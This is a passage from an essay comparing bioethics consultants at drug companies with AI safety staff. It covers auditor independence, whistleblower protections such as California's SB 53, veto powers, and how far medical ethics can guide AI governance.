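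The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company can therefore replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one, or have none, and risk only embarrassment. Drug companies that set up ethics boards in the 1990s were in roughly the same position, except that these six companies made their promise together and in public.

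Illinois will require audits from 2028, so companies there won't be able to drop them. But requiring an audit doesn't guarantee a demanding auditor. Compulsory review of drug trials created the market for commercial review boards, which sponsors choose and pay. If AI companies choose and pay their auditors, we should expect a similar market and similar doubts about it.

California has addressed a different part of the problem with a register of AI auditors. It could help the public find out who is doing this work and trace auditors with bad records. How useful it is depends on whether officials check what auditors tell them. Staff at the federal register of review boards did no such checks, and they accepted a board that government investigators had invented. A register also doesn't determine which auditor examines which company.

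The clearest evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

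The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. Pollution is also easier to measure than an AI model's ability to help a terrorist. Still, Illinois could copy most of the design, with companies paying into a fund and the state assigning the auditors. Basel took a step in this direction when it stopped drug companies from choosing their own review boards.

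An extra difficulty in AI is that few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have probably worked for one of the companies or might want to. A state that picks auditors at random will still be picking from this group.

### Freedom to publish and protection for dissenters

An ethicist who can publish what she finds has some power even if nobody has to follow her advice. Michael West gave his board at Advanced Cell Technology this freedom, and Lilly's four consultants on homeless volunteers negotiated a limited version of it. Most consultants seem to have had less freedom. Zoloth said the first thing one did for a company was sign a nondisclosure form. She didn't think this was so different from keeping patients' secrets, but those belong to the patient, whereas a company's secrets may concern risks to other people.

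These agreements also hide the consultants' successes. Some of Elliott's friends assured him that they had stopped many unethical practices and could give examples if their contracts allowed it. If they were telling the truth, the secrecy damaged their reputation and deprived the profession of the best answer to its critics.

For bioethicists who objected, the most useful protection was often another job. Andrews was a law professor, so she lost influence but kept her livelihood when she resigned from the genome working group. Zoloth noted that the people who argue about whether to consult for free tend to have tenure. Jon Hendrix, a retired professor with a small consulting business, charged two hospital systems a flat rate, which came from a hospital foundation, and he felt this left him free to disagree with them. He had also seen hospitals hire consultants because they knew the consultants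 would agree.

AI safety staff usually work full-time for the company they are supposed to restrain, and often own shares in it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The equivalent for Hall, the ethicist with the lapsed contract, would have been handing back three years of fees. After the report, OpenAI said it wouldn't take anyone's shares and released former employees from the agreements.

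The next month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using such agreements, to let employees contact the board and regulators anonymously, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other methods had failed. They said ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

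California partly closed this gap with its frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A developer of the most advanced models may not punish a covered employee who tells the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to show that the company broke a law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns and keep them informed about what happens after they report.

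This law gives safety staff more legal protection than a company's bioethics consultant ever had for giving unwelcome advice, but ethics staff mostly lack that protection. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Zoë Hitzig's objection to advertising in ChatGPT would probably meet neither condition. The law also protects only reports to officials and managers, not articles in the *New York Times*.

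A law against retaliation is also hard to use when the retaliation is ambiguous. Google said it dismissed Margaret Mitchell for moving confidential files, and a company could give a similar reason under SB 53. An employee who is no longer invited to meetings would have an even weaker case.

### Blocking power backed by law

Of these safeguards, only the institutional review board gives reviewers a legal right to stop a project. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar veto for AI, citing review boards as evidence that a veto can work. The paper's main concern is military use. The veto would apply to handing over a system or deploying it, but not to research or publication. It would come with thresholds set in advance, a right of appeal and protection against retaliation.

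Part of their case is a small mathematical model of how responsibility gets lost. Suppose n people or organisations share the job of preventing a harmful use, and α is the chance that any one of them coordinates with the rest. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then

ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ / n

With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the share is 0.95⁵ / 6, or about 13%. A veto raises the share to 100%, but only because the model defines it that way. The formula describes what happens when everyone can blame someone else, but it is not evidence that a veto would prevent harm.

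Review boards have a more mixed record. The Johns Hopkins board had a veto when it approved the study that killed Ellen Roche. Northwestern's boards used theirs to delay interviews. A veto can help reviewers prevent harm, but they also need the right information and enough time, and they must not focus only on what their own regulator might check.

No American law lets an AI company's safety staff block a release. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission tell developers to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine those that refuse. The Commission would normally use this power after a model is on sale, whereas review boards act beforehand.

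OpenAI's history suggests that formal power inside a company may not be enough either. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, with jobs available to them at Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board hadn't cited safety as its reason, so this didn't test a safety veto. But a safety committee that blocked an important release might have as little support. By contrast, researchers who resent a university review board still obey it, because their university would lose federal money if they didn't.

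### How far medicine is a guide

Some scholars doubt that AI can learn much from medicine. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that medicine's principles work because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe duties to the patient, whereas AI developers answer mainly to their employers. Medicine also has long-standing professional norms and tried ways of applying its principles, and negligent doctors can be sued or lose their licences.

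All of this is true of doctors, but much less so of bioethicists. A bioethicist advising a drug company had no licence to lose and no duty to a patient, and her colleagues disagreed about whether she should be advising it at all. Her position is closer to that of an AI company's ethicist than a doctor's is to an AI engineer's. The Tuskegee study also gives reason to doubt how much shared aims and professional duties achieve without legal accountability, since the researchers who ran it belonged to a profession that already had those aims and duties.

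The philosopher Carissa Véliz is more hopeful in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* (2019). She thinks technology should borrow medicine's ethical codes, ethics committees and respect for autonomy. Mittelstadt might reply that codes and committees work only under the right conditions, and the bioethicists' experience with companies mostly supports him. Their codes had no enforcement, and their committees faded when an executive left. But review boards show that a government can create some of the missing conditions by law, without waiting for a profession to mature. This makes Véliz's proposal more practical than Mittelstadt's argument suggests, provided the law also backs the committees that technology borrows.

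The principle of autonomy is harder to carry over from bioethics to AI. A person can refuse to join a drug trial, and the Tuskegee syphilis study shows why that matters. People can refuse to use a chatbot too, but if criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients won't have consented to that risk. A review board also judges one study at a time, with a stated purpose and a known group of subjects. A general-purpose model has millions of users with different purposes, so a committee can't review its uses in the same way.

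Other differences help AI staff. First, outsiders can check some of their findings, which they can't do with an ethicist's recommendation. If a safety researcher says that a model can break into a bank's systems, another team with access to the model can test the claim. A manager can't dismiss the result as one person's opinion, and an evaluator who misses something obvious risks being found out. Outsiders can't check a researcher's view of how much risk is acceptable in the same way, because that is a judgment much like an ethicist's. They also need access to the model, which the company controls.

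AI researchers also have scarce, expensive skills. A drug company that lost an ethicist could easily find another, but AI companies compete hard for people who understand their models, so a researcher who threatens to leave is harder to ignore. This may not help her much if she leaves alone, though. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team when the team's two leaders left.

Staff have more leverage when they act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which helped the American military analyse drone footage, and some resigned in protest. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. No group of bioethicists ever had that kind of leverage over a drug company, since most were part-time consultants who had never met one another's clients.

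Employees don't always use this leverage to push for caution. The 700 people who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023 were defending their chief executive against the board, and many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale. Companies can also reverse what employees win. In February 2025, less than seven years after the protest over Maven, Google removed the promise about weapons from its AI principles.
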